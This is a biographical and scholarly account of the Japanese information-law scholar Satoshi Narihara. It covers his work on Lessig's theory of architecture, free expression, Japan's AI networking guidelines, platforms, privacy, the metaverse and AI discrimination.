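# Satoshi Narihara (成原慧): career and work in information law

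## Education, the University of Tokyo and his book on free expression, 2001 to 2016

Satoshi Narihara (成原慧, born 1982) is a Japanese scholar of information law and an associate professor at Kyushu University. Information law is the study of the legal rules on producing, sharing and using information. It includes free speech, privacy, data protection and online platforms, which connect users and set the conditions under which they interact.

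Narihara studied philosophy at Waseda University in Tokyo from April 2001 to March 2005. According to the University of Vienna's *Curriculum Vitae* for him, he then studied information law at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Interdisciplinary Information Studies, taking the master's course from April 2006 to March 2008 and the doctoral course from April 2008 to April 2012. For the last two years of the doctoral course, he held a fellowship for young scientists from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), a public research funder. He was an assistant professor of information law at the same university's Interfaculty Initiative in Information Studies from May 2012 to April 2015.

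Narihara does not appear to hold a doctorate. Kyushu University's *Faculty Members' Page* lists a BA from Waseda, a master's degree from Tokyo and completion of the doctoral course. More precisely, he left the course after earning the required credits, according to the author's note in the National Diet Library's record of his 2016 book, *表現の自由とアーキテクチャ*. Many Japanese scholars in law and the humanities finish doctoral study this way, without submitting a thesis.

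### Lessig's four regulators

The writer who drew Narihara to the subject was Lawrence Lessig, an American constitutional lawyer who in the 1990s asked what, besides law, governs people's conduct online. In a profile by the Harvard-Yenching Institute, Narihara names Lessig's theory of regulation as the source of his interest: "This philosophical inspiration drove me to the world of cyber law." (Outside academia, he adds, he would have wanted to be an architect.)

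Lessig uses "regulation" broadly to mean the constraining effect of any action or policy, and he distinguishes four sources of constraint. Law constrains people through commands backed by the threat of state punishment, social norms through community disapproval, and the market through price. Architecture is the physical or technical design of an environment, which makes some actions possible and others hard or impossible.

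A driver on a residential street faces four kinds of constraint. The speed limit is law, the neighbours' glares are a norm, the cost of fuel is a market constraint, and a speed bump is architecture. The driver can break the limit and risk the fine, or ignore the neighbours, but the bump slows the car whatever the driver thinks of it, even with no police officer there. If the town council requires bumps on every such street, it regulates drivers by regulating the street, which Lessig calls indirect regulation. Online, the counterpart of the street is software, or "code", which programmers can redesign far more cheaply and precisely than a town can rebuild its roads.

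In 2014, Narihara published a two-part study of this theory, "The Constitution and its Context", which runs to some seventy pages. In the first part, *憲法とコンテクスト（１）*, he starts by observing that people enact, amend and interpret a constitution among other laws, and among social, economic and technical facts that keep changing. Lessig's method for coping with such change is "translation", in which a judge adjusts how a provision applies to preserve what it was meant to protect. The standard example is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Olmstead* (1928), which applied an old protection against searches to the tapping of telephones.

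The second part, *憲法とコンテクスト（２・完）*, traces Lessig's move from constitutional interpretation to regulation. Lessig had clerked for the judge Richard Posner and taught at the University of Chicago, where scholars of law and economics had shown that markets and norms can often regulate behavior in place of law. They concluded that the state could do less. Lessig and some younger colleagues, whom he named the New Chicago School, accepted the premise but concluded that the state could do more, by using law to steer the norms, markets and architecture that regulate people.

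Lessig's example of duelling shows how this might work with a norm. Among the elite of the old American South, a man who refused a duel was considered a coward. Criminal penalties made duelling more dangerous, so refusing looked even more cowardly. Barring duellists from public office changed what refusing meant, since a man could now decline on the grounds that he owed the community his service.

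Narihara shows that Lessig also feared the power he was describing, because a government that regulates indirectly can hide its role. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that stopped publicly funded clinics from giving advice on abortion, and on Lessig's reading the government was using the norms of medical practice to hide a policy of its own. Code usually doesn't let people disobey and take the punishment, as they can with a legal rule, so it leaves less room for civil disobedience, a theme Narihara took up again in his later work at Kyushu. The engineers who write code are also unelected.

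Courts are not an easy remedy either. In 1996 two federal district courts ruled against the Communications Decency Act, which restricted indecent material online, after making findings of fact about the nature of the internet. Lessig objected that the internet has no fixed nature. Its designers can change it, so a court that strikes down a law because of the internet's current design helps to decide how it will develop. He inferred that judges would grow reluctant to settle such questions, and that citizens would have to deliberate and choose which values the design should reflect.

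Narihara has mixed views of Lessig's theory. He finds an important ambiguity in *Code*, Lessig's main book, about whether the problem is that the state regulates through companies or that companies regulate at all. He also objects that Lessig calls for a worldwide constitutional politics of the internet without explaining who would take part, how they would decide or what would ensure real deliberation. He doubts that the theory can be applied to Japanese law unchanged, since Japanese lawyers give less weight to the original meaning of a constitution and are warier of claims to decide constitutional values in the people's name.

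Narihara mostly keeps a way of working, in which lawyers who deal with new technology study the history of the rights at stake, because they have to know what a right once protected before they can adapt it. They also need economics and sociology to see how regulation operates, though they must make the value judgment themselves. He also concludes that speech can change legal and social practice but can also build social meanings that hold other people down. Lessig's example is the repeated assertion that women are inferior, which lowers the standing of the women who would have to answer it.

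### The argument of *Freedom of Expression and Architecture*

Keiso Shobo published the book in June 2016. By then Narihara had left the University of Tokyo for the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, part of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), which he joined in November 2015. Chapter 1 keeps the subject and subtitle of the 2014 study, and the other seven move from Lessig to free expression.

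In the preface, *はしがき* (2016), Narihara disagrees with how writers in Japan had usually read Lessig. They tended to stress that architecture makes law less important, and that the firms that design and manage it, such as Google, might come to hold more power than states. He thinks the state and the intermediaries (businesses that carry or host other people's information, such as internet providers, search engines and social networks) conflict in some areas and depend on each other in others, with no guarantee that they will cooperate well.

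He had worked out much of the reasoning as a doctoral student in a 2011 article, *情報社会における法とアーキテクチャの関係についての試論的考察*, and he returns to its subject in chapter 2 of the book. The article begins with how architecture differs from law. Law mostly punishes an act afterwards, while architecture prevents it. A legal threat works only on people who foresee the penalty, but a filter blocks a page even for users who don't know the filter exists. Law also needs officials who follow a procedure, whereas software can enforce a restriction without human judgment.

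Narihara claims only that the contrast between architecture and law holds in typical cases, such as encryption that controls access, and he builds his analysis on those. There are exceptions on both sides. Surveillance is a form of architecture, but it mainly makes some other rule easier to enforce. On the law side, the legal philosopher Kaoru Ando had pointed out that a Japanese statute lets the police stop certain crimes before they happen.

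A system that screens speech in advance can block lawful material by mistake, and the public loses the chance to see the restriction and argue about it. Narihara warns that when the state is behind such a system, the effect may be as severe as that of prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which courts in the free-speech tradition treat with particular suspicion.

Private companies own much of this architecture, and Narihara considers an objection to Lessig from the constitutional scholar Kazushi Ogura. Ogura argued that users choose among services, so code that works against their interests is unlikely to win, and that open standards bodies wrote much of the most important code. Narihara replies that this depends on the market, because users have little real choice where network effects favour a few large firms and users cannot see how a system controls them. The reply seems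 right, but it establishes only a problem of legitimacy, not a breach of constitutional rights, and Narihara accepts that limit. The American scholar Paul Berman had proposed that courts review private code under the constitution, and Narihara thinks the proposal cannot succeed as long as lawyers understand constitutional rights as rights against the state.

So he turns to what the state does through private hands. A government has trouble reaching huge numbers of speakers, many of them anonymous or abroad. It can reach an internet provider, a search engine or a maker of devices much more easily, and it can order the firm to install a restriction or ban the tools that get round it. This has a real advantage over purely private control, since a legislature has debated the rule. It also has costs:

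- A user who meets a blocked page may not realise that a government policy lies behind it, and voters cannot correct a policy they cannot see.
- Statutes often contain principles that call for weighing one consideration against another, while programs generally run on fixed rules, so something is lost when engineers turn the statute into code.
- The available technology may block more than the law forbids.

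In 2011, Narihara proposed procedural remedies: arrangements that make the state's responsibility visible, and a way to report a system's actual effects back to the legislature.

He returned to the subject of intermediary firms in "Intermediaries of Information Flow and Freedom of Expression" (情報流通の媒介者と表現の自由), a ten-page article published in the journal *Nextcom* in 2015. The KAKEN grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) lists the article under a grant he led from 2013 to 2015 on multi-layered regulation in the information age. Chapter 4 of the book places the same problem in the history of American free-speech law, moving from the regulation of speech through proxies to regulation through those who design and manage architecture.

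Lessig's theory makes it hard to say when the constitution applies to software. If private arrangements always rest partly on law, as Lessig held, almost any software could count as indirect state regulation. Narihara argued in 2011 that this is a matter of degree, depending on how far the law determines the design. If a state body installs the system, or a statute obliges a company to install it, the restriction is the state's act and courts should review it. If the law merely protects or permits a company's own design, whether the constitution applies depends on how closely the state is involved. For these harder cases Narihara borrowed from Nobuyoshi Ashibe, a Japanese constitutional scholar who had drawn on American doctrine to argue that courts may treat a private act as the state's own when the state's involvement in it is important enough.

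That test determines which restrictions a court may examine, but not how strictly. Narihara said in 2011 that constitutional scholarship had no adequate framework for deciding how strict the review should be, and he left the question for later work. He takes it up in the central part of the book. In Chapter 3 he reviews the main justifications for free speech (the marketplace of ideas, democratic self-government and individual autonomy), looking for guidelines for designing architecture that serves them. In his view architecture can protect expression as well as restrict it, and the preface lists filters, technical copyright protection and encryption among the means by which it does either. In Chapter 4 he reworks the legal doctrine to fit restrictions imposed through the designers and managers of systems as well as those imposed directly on speakers.

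The last four chapters apply the argument to particular fields, using largely American material. Chapter 5 treats the control of sexual material online as the prototype of internet speech regulation, from the Communications Decency Act through two later child-protection statutes to measures against child pornography. Chapter 6 covers copyright, including the rules against breaking technical protection and the fight over the SOPA bill. It also considers the freedom of both those who run the architecture and those who use it. In this scheme, intermediaries can be instruments of the state or private censors, but they also have liberties of their own that the state can infringe. Chapter 7 covers national security, including the cases of WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden. A supplementary chapter compares how Europe, the United States and Japan handle the "right to be forgotten", the claim that a search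 engine should remove certain results about a person.

The book won the Encouragement Prize of the Telecom Social Science Award on 24 March 2017. That year Narihara also published a reply to the legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya (大屋雄裕) in the yearbook of Japan's legal philosophers. Ohya had written essays on freedom and surveillance since at least 2004, and Narihara had cited them in 2011 on how architecture acts in advance and affects people who do not notice it. The title of the five-page reply, "Where the Theory of Architecture Is Going" (アーキテクチャ論の行方), suggests that the two were arguing about the theory as a whole more than about any one doctrine of free speech. In 2020 both were among the six editors of a volume on artificial intelligence, people and society.

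## At the communications ministry's research institute, 2015 to 2018

Narihara was a senior researcher at the Institute for Information and Communications Policy from 1 November 2015 to 28 February 2018. According to his CV at the University of Vienna, he was also a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo for the same period.

The institute does research on communications policy for the ministry, and in these years it also ran expert meetings on artificial intelligence. Narihara worked in its research department, which Masaki Fukuda (福田雅樹) headed until mid-2017.

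### What the ministry meant by AI networking

The expert meetings were mainly about what happens when many AI systems connect, which the ministry called "AI networking" (AIネットワーク化). In April 2016 the institute defined this as building and improving communications networks that have AI as a component. By mid-2017 the ministry was defining it as AI systems connecting to the internet or another network, and so forming networks with one another or with other kinds of system. The newer definition's focus on AI systems suited a project whose main product would be guidelines for AI developers.

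The ministry expected AI networking to develop in four stages:

1. An AI system helps people on its own, perhaps over the internet, without coordinating with other AI systems.
2. AI systems form networks and coordinate automatically within each field of society.
3. These networks extend people's own abilities.
4. People and AI networks live side by side.

The last two stages are vague. The second stage raises the clearest legal problem, because two systems that each work as their makers intended can still cause an accident together if neither maker planned for the other's product. Fukuda, who later edited a book on the subject with Narihara, listed failed coordination between systems among the risks, along with the difficulty of controlling a system that keeps interacting with others.

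The institute gave more everyday examples in slides from December 2017. A self-driving car could take an older person in a remote area to hospital, but an attacker could tamper with it and cause a crash. Sensors on a bridge could feed data to an AI system that spots damage and sends a robot to repair it, but the bridge may fall if the system misses the damage.

The ministry called the society it was aiming for the "Wisdom Network Society" (智連社会), written with 智 (wisdom) instead of the common 知 (knowledge). Its ideals included benefits for everyone, human dignity and individual autonomy, fair competition, and AI that is transparent and controllable. Few people would object to these ideals, but they gave developers little practical guidance.

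### From the Takamatsu meeting to the draft guidelines

The ministry's work on AI began before Narihara arrived. A study group under Jun Murai of Keio University reported in June 2015. A second panel, on AI networking, first met on 2 February 2016. Its chair, Osamu Sudo, was a professor in the same part of the University of Tokyo where Narihara was a visiting researcher. According to the institute's slides, the panel was to look ahead to the 2040s, decide what kind of society to aim for, and assess the effects and risks along the way. It published an interim report on 15 April 2016, two weeks before the G7 information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu.

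Japan hosted that meeting and used it to propose international principles for AI research and development. A news report beforehand, Nation Thailand's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), described the plan as international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply". The handout for the meeting, the ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, was milder. It took the guidelines of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, on privacy and security as its model, and asked only that developers take the principles into account. It proposed eight:

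- **Transparency:** people can explain and verify what the AI network system does.
- **User assistance:** the system helps users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose.
- **Controllability:** humans can control the system.
- **Security:** the system is robust and dependable.
- **Safety:** the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
- **Privacy:** the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
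- **Ethics:** researchers respect human dignity and individual autonomy in their work.
- **Accountability:** researchers and developers answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

In June 2016 the second panel reported on the effects and risks of AI networking. In October the ministry announced the panel's successor, the Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議), again under Sudo. Tsuchiya (2018) told a United Nations forum on the information society that the conference's tasks were to assess the impact and risks of AI networking in each sector, contribute to international discussion of development guidelines, and study issues in the use of AI.

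A subcommittee under Susumu Hirano of Chuo University prepared the draft guidelines. Its terms of reference called for a draft that could serve as a basis for international discussion. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists sat on it with people from NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, IBM and other companies, and Google joined in December 2016. The subcommittee therefore included some of the firms that the guidelines would affect. In February 2017 the members heard about the European Parliament's proposals for civil law rules on robotics, and in May about the debate abroad over whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

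The Conference published the draft on 28 July 2017 as part of its yearly report. By then the eight principles had become nine, according to the ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The new principle, collaboration, is the one most closely tied to AI networking. Developers were to pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with one another.

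The guidelines were soft law, meaning they were not legally binding but were meant to shape conduct. The ministry's documents suggest several reasons for this choice. Companies can provide AI services from abroad, so the institute wanted an international debate that included companies, universities, officials and the public. Japan could offer a text to the G7 and the OECD, but it could not legislate for their members. The government also wanted to encourage AI development while keeping people safe. However, developers can ignore soft law, and Fukuda acknowledged in 2022 that the effectiveness of non-binding guidelines is a problem.

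The ministry added guidelines on the use of AI in August 2019. In April 2024, it and the economy ministry published the AI Guidelines for Business, which drew partly on the 2017 text (Iino 飯野, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, 2024). The business guidelines remain non-binding in version 1.2 of March 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

### What Narihara did there

Narihara took part in this work as an official. According to the minutes, he attended the subcommittee's first five meetings, in November and December 2016 and in February, April and May 2017. He also attended meetings of the full Conference in June, July, October and December 2017. Each time, his name appears among the ministry staff, under his title at the institute, and the experts are listed separately as members. One of those members was Takehiro Ohya, the legal philosopher to whom Narihara published a reply in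 2017.

His department probably acted as the Conference's secretariat. The institute held the Conference, and from November 2018 the same department was the secretariat of the AI Governance Study Group, a panel under the Conference that Narihara later joined. The secretariat presented the draft report at the meeting of 1 June 2017, but the minutes do not name the speaker. A researcher in his position would normally have helped to prepare papers for the members, though no document found credits him with any part of the guidelines. The record does not show who wrote the first draft or whether he influenced any of the principles.

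### His own account of the subject

Narihara's own views are easier to find in "The Possibility and Problems of AI Network Law" (AIネットワーク法の可能性と課題), a talk he gave to a study group on communications law on 18 July 2017, ten days before the Conference published the draft guidelines. He listed both his Tokyo and ministry affiliations. His outline began with an old dispute about whether cyberlaw is a subject at all. In the 1990s the American judge Frank Easterbrook had compared it to a "law of the horse", a course that would collect cases about horse sales and horse kicks with no principle connecting them. Lessig answered that lawyers can learn something general from cyberspace, namely how law and architecture relate. The American scholar Ryan Calo later made a similar case for robot law, on the grounds that robots have bodies, behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and strike people as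 social beings.

Narihara asked what would play that role for AI, and whether lawyers should focus on AI itself or on AI networking. The outline leaves both questions open. AI researchers have no agreed definition of AI, so he proposed that the important feature for legal purposes is that a system's outputs, or the program itself, can change through learning. A lawyer might choose this feature because a court will find it harder to decide whether the maker or the user is responsible for harm if the product has changed since it was sold.

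Much of the outline deals with problems that existing fields of law partly cover. When AI causes an accident, the developer or user may be liable in tort, the manufacturer may face product liability, and criminal charges may follow. AI that builds profiles of people may violate their privacy. A few platforms may come to hold most of the data and content, which is a matter for competition law.

He also noted a conflict between rules for physical things, which have put safety first, and rules for information and the internet, which have put freedom first. Both kinds of rules apply to a self-driving car, and Narihara thought the law would have to reconcile them. Under the same heading, he listed how to divide work between binding law and soft law, and how governing the development of AI relates to governing its use. The ministry took up the latter issue when it moved on to guidelines for use.

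The outline then discusses whether an AI system could ever hold rights and duties. Under present law, only human beings and legal entities such as companies can hold them, so people and firms such as developers and users are responsible for AI. Narihara thought that lawyers might need to discuss giving AI rights and duties in future, and he cited the European Parliament's idea of an "electronic person". He countered the suggestion that AI could have human rights by citing the dignity of the individual, the principle on which the Japanese constitution rests.

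He ended with what he called a choice of values. The European Parliament, the engineers' association IEEE and the Conference itself all wanted to keep humans at the centre, but the philosopher Luciano Floridi had made that position seem less absolute. Narihara contrasted a society in which people master information technology with one in which the technology incorporates them, and put a question mark after the second. Although he worked for the ministry that was promoting a human-centred society, he presented human-centredness as a position that still needed defending.

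Four months later, Kobundo published *AIがつなげる社会* ("The Society that AI Connects"), a 389-page book on law and policy for the age of AI networks, edited by Fukuda, Shuya Hayashi (林秀弥) and Narihara (2017). Fukuda, who had by then left the institute for Osaka University, wrote the opening chapter on AI networking and its governance. Narihara wrote the chapter on principles and guidelines for AI research and development, which he had just spent months working on at the ministry. He also joined a roundtable on the effects and risks of AI networking and on using scenarios to study them. The other speakers, Yoichiro Itakura, Arisa Ema, Tatsuya Kurosaka and Takafumi Nakanishi, had all sat on the subcommittee.

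The book is thus partly an account of the ministry's project by people who worked on it, so it is well informed but not independent. The editors approached the subject differently. In *AIネットワークをめぐる競争的エコシステム構築に向けた社会科学研究*, Hayashi presented the book as a product of research on competition in AI networks and treated innovative research and fair competition as preconditions for AI networking. In Hayashi's account, governance should protect users and stop risks from spreading to third parties and society. A Chinese edition of the book followed in 2020.

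Narihara left the ministry at the end of February 2018 and started at Kyushu University the next day. On 5 March he spoke in Tokyo at an IEEE event on Japan's vision for "Ethically Aligned Design", the association's statement on the ethics of autonomous systems, which he had cited in his July outline. His talk, "Ethically Aligned Design, Networking and Utilization of AI", covered the statement alongside the ministry's theme of networking and the use of AI, to which the Conference was then turning.

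In 2020 he published a nine-page article in English, "AI Networking and its Governance: Autonomy, Complexity and Meta-Design", in the first issue of the *Artificial Intelligence-Big Data-Cyber Security Law Review*. His CV gives only the title, so what he means by the three terms in the subtitle has to be inferred from his earlier work.

"Autonomy" could mean people's ability to decide for themselves, which the 2017 outline lists among the human rights at stake, or machines' ability to act without human instruction at each step. The two can conflict, for example when an AI system steers a user's choices. "Complexity" fits the main worry about AI networking, that systems from many developers will interact in ways nobody planned. "Meta-design" generally means designing the conditions under which other people design. In an AI network, where no single developer controls the whole, this would mean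 setting standards and procedures for everyone who builds a part of it. That would extend the question he had taken from Lessig about who should decide which values an architecture reflects.

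## Research at Kyushu University from 2018: platforms, privacy and AI

Narihara became an associate professor at Kyushu University on 1 March 2018. The University of Vienna's CV for him also lists two visiting posts. From July 2018 to March 2023 he was a visiting researcher at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, an AI centre run by the national research institute RIKEN. From November 2021 to March 2023 he was also a visiting associate professor in the Future Robotics Organization at Waseda, where he had studied philosophy.

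NII's researcher page, *Narihara Satoshi 成原 慧*, lists him on ten grant projects that began in 2016 or later. He led two of them, a comparison of free expression and privacy law in Japan, the United States and Europe (2016–2019) and an attempt at a theory of platforms for information law (2021–2024). Other scholars led the remaining eight, whose subjects include online copyright infringement, personal data protection, information about alternative medicine and, from 2024, competition law and AI regulation.

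### Can anyone disobey architecture?

In his 2014 study of Lessig, Narihara discussed the worry that code leaves little room for civil disobedience. He returned to it in a 2019 talk to Japan's association of legal philosophers, asking in the title whether there is a freedom to disobey law or to disobey architecture. That year he also published a 21-page article on the two freedoms, 「法に従わない自由」と「アーキテクチャに従わない自由」, in Kyushu University's law journal.

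Someone who objects to a ban on a pamphlet can publish it openly, go to trial and ask the public to reconsider the ban. If a filter blocks the same text from being uploaded, it isn't published, there is no trial, and there may be no public argument. In *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Tien argues that regulation by architecture threatens both the concept of law and public accountability.

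Narihara's fullest statement on the point is in his final report on the 2016–2019 grant, which lists the article among its results. He observes that information rights increasingly depend on institutions and architecture that people have built. For instance, a person can hardly speak online without a network, or keep a message private without a secure one. But he also finds that the power to challenge existing institutions and architecture, and to demand that they be rebuilt, is at the core of free expression and privacy. He calls this a "right to deconstruction" (脱構築への権利). It does not go as far as a right to break through the filter, since the objector asks for a different filter. Narihara offers the idea as an outlook and leaves open whether and how anyone could use it in court.

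His 2020 chapter, "Is Architecture still a Threat to Freedom?", appeared in a book on libertarian paternalism, the view that institutions may use nudges to steer people towards better choices. A nudge changes how choices are presented without removing any option, for example by putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. If architecture can steer people this gently, the older fear of it may seem exaggerated. Narihara had published on privacy nudges in 2017, so he was already interested in design that helps users as well as design that restricts them.

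In 2019 Narihara joined a research project led to its final report, *人工知能社会における正義と自由* (2021), by Makoto Usami, a legal philosopher at Kyoto University. The report separates legal problems that technical progress will ease, such as accidents with self-driving cars, from those it will make worse. Usami put the steering of consumers in the second group. Targeted advertising leads people back towards what they, and others like them, have chosen before. Every option remains formally open to them, but they are less and less likely to take an unfamiliar one. Usami criticised theories of freedom for looking mostly at whether options exist. Narihara worked on autonomy for the project, and Takehiro Ohya, with whom he had debated architecture in 2017, worked on freedom.

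The Japanese sociologist Kensuke Suzuki sees architecture differently. He has defined it as a design that encourages people to decide for themselves within a certain range. In his account, designers predict what users will do, but users still choose freely, and they participate in the system because their choices change its next predictions.

Yukihiro Hayashida, a legal scholar at the University of Kitakyushu who recounts Suzuki's view in *アーキテクチャにおける主体論に向けた予備的考察* (2024), is more pessimistic about online services. Hayashida examines a proposal by Fujio Toriumi and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto for "informational health". Toriumi and Yamamoto want services to show users where information comes from and how it was filtered, and to offer check-ups on how one-sided the information each user consumes has become. Users could then reflect before choosing.

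Hayashida shares the aim but doubts that redesign will achieve it, because there would still be far more information online than anyone has time to weigh. Nor can people save careful thought for the information that deserves it, since identifying that information already takes careful thought. Hayashida also cites a 2023 survey in which 41.6% of social media users said they used it to kill time, and he argues that people who go online without a particular purpose have no particular reason to stop.

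The argument is aimed at Toriumi and Yamamoto, but it also bears on Narihara's right to deconstruction, which depends on somebody noticing how a system works and caring enough to object. Narihara's proposal requires fewer such people, however, because a handful of journalists, campaigners or litigants can force a platform to explain or change its design for everyone else, whereas informational health depends on the habits of ordinary users.

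### When privacy and free expression conflict

The 2016–2019 grant project examined the relationship between privacy and freedom of the press. Lawyers have long weighed the two against each other as opposing interests, and Narihara wanted a framework that also covers cases in which they support each other.

Surveillance is the clearest of these cases. People who think the state may be reading their messages become more careful about what they say, so privacy protects speech and with it democratic debate. Narihara helped translate a book on this theme by the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove. He found another case in his work on fake news. Campaigns can use personal data to target political advertising at particular voters and steer how they vote. Restricting the advertisements would restrict speech, but limiting how campaigns use the data may reduce the manipulation without banning any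 speech.

In Narihara's account, privacy also protects individuals from discrimination and from having their decisions manipulated, which free expression does not do. This makes it hard to reduce either right to the other. Both are based on individual autonomy and democracy, and he thinks lawmakers, courts and system designers should use those two values as their guide when the rights conflict.

In his account, platforms increasingly make the first decision through the way they design and run their systems. Courts and other state bodies make a second decision that controls the first, and they must make sure that users and third parties have a chance to object.

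Suppose a newspaper story about a man's arrest for a minor offence ten years ago still appears whenever an employer searches for his name. He asks the search company to remove the result, and the company weighs his privacy against the public's interest in finding the story. If it refuses, he can go to court. In 2017 Japan's Supreme Court held that a court may order removal only when it is clear that the person's interest in keeping the facts private outweighs the reasons for showing the result. Narihara reads this as a cautious standard, which the court based on the search company's role in balancing privacy and public access.

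If the company agrees to the removal instead, the man has no reason to sue. But the newspaper becomes harder to find, and readers may never learn that anything has gone. Including third parties matters here because, unless the newspaper was notified and could object, courts would hear only from people whose requests had failed, and nobody would check whether a company was removing too much.

Narihara found that lower courts had made the Supreme Court's standard more concrete but disagreed about what "clear" requires. They also disagreed about whether removing a search result is a form of prior restraint, which would give a judge a further reason to refuse removal. He called for a more uniform and precise standard.

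He also compared how other legal systems divide the task. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms wide immunity for what their users post, which protects expression but leaves people few ways to get private information taken down. European data protection law puts more pressure on platforms and gives individuals more help, but it has led to disputes over how far the right to be forgotten should reach. The difference is narrowing, since fears of election manipulation have strengthened calls in the United States for tighter protection of personal data.

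The weak point in Narihara's scheme is the second decision, because most people whom a company turns down will not go to court, so the company's decision will usually stand. The sociologist of law Ichiro Ozaki raised a related doubt in 2022, in a published response to papers on social media by Narihara and two other scholars. Hayashida reports that Ozaki suggested the speed and volume of online information may now exceed law's ability to respond. The doubt is less serious for search results, because a result that has been up for ten years will still be there when the court rules. But a false rumour can do its damage in an afternoon, so a ruling may come too late to matter. In such cases much depends on how the platform designed its system beforehand, and Narihara asks for transparency, accountability and participation at that stage too.

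### What platforms do, and the blocking of pirate sites

Narihara's 2020 article, also a product of the grant, explains why platforms are a problem for information law. A platform simultaneously carries other people's information, accumulates data about them, and designs the architecture in which they act. Narihara argues that lawyers can work out how to regulate a platform, and what to hold it responsible for, by looking at how these roles relate and how far apart they are.

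A social network shows why this could help. When it only passes on a message, it resembles a telephone company, and there is a good case for not blaming it for the content. When it uses information about a reader to put that message at the top of their screen, it combines all three roles, and the comparison with a telephone company no longer works. The analysis gives lawyers some direction, but it does not settle how much ranking a platform may do before it becomes responsible for the result.

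Narihara has also written about internet providers, intermediaries with a much simpler role. In 2018 the Japanese government encouraged them to block sites that carried pirated manga, and he published an article on the legal problems of blocking that year. He later discussed these problems on a panel that included lawyers and the manga artist Ken Akamatsu.

To block one site, a provider has to check which addresses its customers are trying to reach, including customers who have never visited a pirate site. The Japanese constitution and the Telecommunications Business Act both protect the secrecy of communications. According to Narihara, this protection broadly shields internet users' privacy because it covers metadata, such as who contacted whom, as well as the content of messages. It also supports free expression by strictly limiting when the government or an intermediary may cut off a communication.

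Narihara nonetheless accepted that parts of the law on secrecy need revision if it is to protect expression and privacy effectively. The communications industry now has many layers, run by companies in different countries, so a rule that binds a Japanese internet provider may not affect a foreign firm that hosts the pirated pages.

### Gods of the metaverse

In "Architecture and the Law of the Metaverse", Narihara (2022) applied his ideas about platforms to the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that people enter through digital figures called avatars. The article's subtitle describes the metaverse as a "platform for world creation". The article won the Nextcom Paper Award for 2023, which he received in February 2024.

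He had addressed that theme in June 2022 in a two-page comment for a study group at the communications ministry, written in response to a presentation by the computer scientist Ichiro Sato. In *メタバースのシステム構成論的な考察* (2022), Sato argues that public discussion had focused on virtual worlds and avatars and neglected the underlying systems. Outside businesses build many of the worlds on a platform that another company runs.

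Narihara compares these outside businesses to gods. Each creates a world and sets its rules, which work like laws of nature for the people inside. For example, a boundary that stops one avatar from coming too close to another can protect privacy. A god may also make arbitrary rules, but many gods compete for inhabitants. Narihara likens this arrangement to the philosopher Robert Nozick's utopia, a framework in which people can found different kinds of communities and choose among them. He also compares it to Mastodon, a social network of linked but separately run servers.

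None of these gods is all-powerful, because the platform's "meta-architecture" limits what they can build. Content moderation therefore extends beyond removing posts to deciding what kinds of world to allow. The platform company also faces limits, such as transmission delays and the need to spread a world over several servers. It has rivals too, and Narihara gives the state, which he calls a "god on earth", the job of maintaining competition among them through its competition and communications authorities.

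Competition protects users only if they can leave. Somebody whose friends, purchases and reputation are all in one world may tolerate a lot before moving to another, so Nozick's framework would need rules on what people can take with them. Users may also find it hard to compare worlds. Narihara points out that metaverse companies do not publish how their systems are built, so outsiders have to guess from similar systems and from what is physically possible.

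The comment also departs from Lessig, whose theory treats code as something that programmers can shape almost at will. Narihara notes that servers and networks leave the designers of a metaverse much less choice. States can regulate the servers and cables inside their borders, so if companies put servers close to their users to reduce delay, a government will find it easier to regulate the virtual worlds that its citizens use. Free expression and the secrecy of communications limit how much it may regulate them.

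Narihara thinks the amount of regulation a virtual world needs depends on what people do there. A world for games may need little more than protection for children and consumers and measures against addiction. If a world takes over functions of real life, it may need rules equivalent to those outside. He is sceptical that the metaverse raises any new legal problems, since lawyers have already debated the ownership of virtual goods in online games, the protection of gig workers, and Twitter's suspension of accounts.

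In *仮想空間の法律問題に対する基本的な視点* (2022), Souichirou Kozuka accepts that many of the rules inside a virtual world will come from terms of service and architecture. He argues that lawyers should develop rules for cases where the virtual and real worlds meet, much as they have for disputes that involve two countries. His basic principle is that the real world should take priority, so activity in a virtual world must not undermine policies and values already settled outside it. He doubts that people will have to restrict what they do in real life for the sake of a virtual world, at least for now.

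In his comment, Narihara also gives the real world priority, but largely because virtual worlds physically depend on it, and he allows that they could make the real world seem less absolute. Kozuka's principle is more useful to a judge. It is less helpful in a dispute that stays within the platform, such as one between a world's creator and the company that refuses to host it, which is the relationship Narihara describes with his layers of gods.

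### Discrimination and the autonomy of machines

Narihara's chapter "How to Confront Discrimination by AI" appeared in 2022 in *Technology and Discrimination*, a collection edited by Moe Miyashita. He had already spoken on discrimination and fairness in the age of AI during Usami's project, and in 2023 he published an article on discrimination and sorting, which he placed "between privacy and data protection". In his grant report, he names protection from discrimination as one of the purposes of privacy, which explains why an information lawyer would take up the subject.

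When an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, limits on the personal data the employer may collect also limit the grounds on which the system can sort people. A known gap in this approach is that a system can often infer information that nobody gave it. The book's publisher specialises in the rights of Japan's Buraku communities, whose members have long faced discrimination. An address can be enough to link a family to such a community, even if no database records the connection. Privacy law therefore needs support from rules about the decisions themselves.

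The last of these works, *Personal Autonomy and Machine Autonomy in Human–Robot Interaction*, took the longest to appear. His CV lists it twice as forthcoming, but Cambridge University Press published it online on 7 December 2024 as chapter 29 of a handbook on the law of human-robot interaction. Narihara writes that modern law rests on respect for each person as an autonomous individual, but that even lawyers use "autonomous" in several senses. Engineers also use the word for robots. He tries to distinguish personal autonomy from machine autonomy by looking at privacy and free expression when people use robots.

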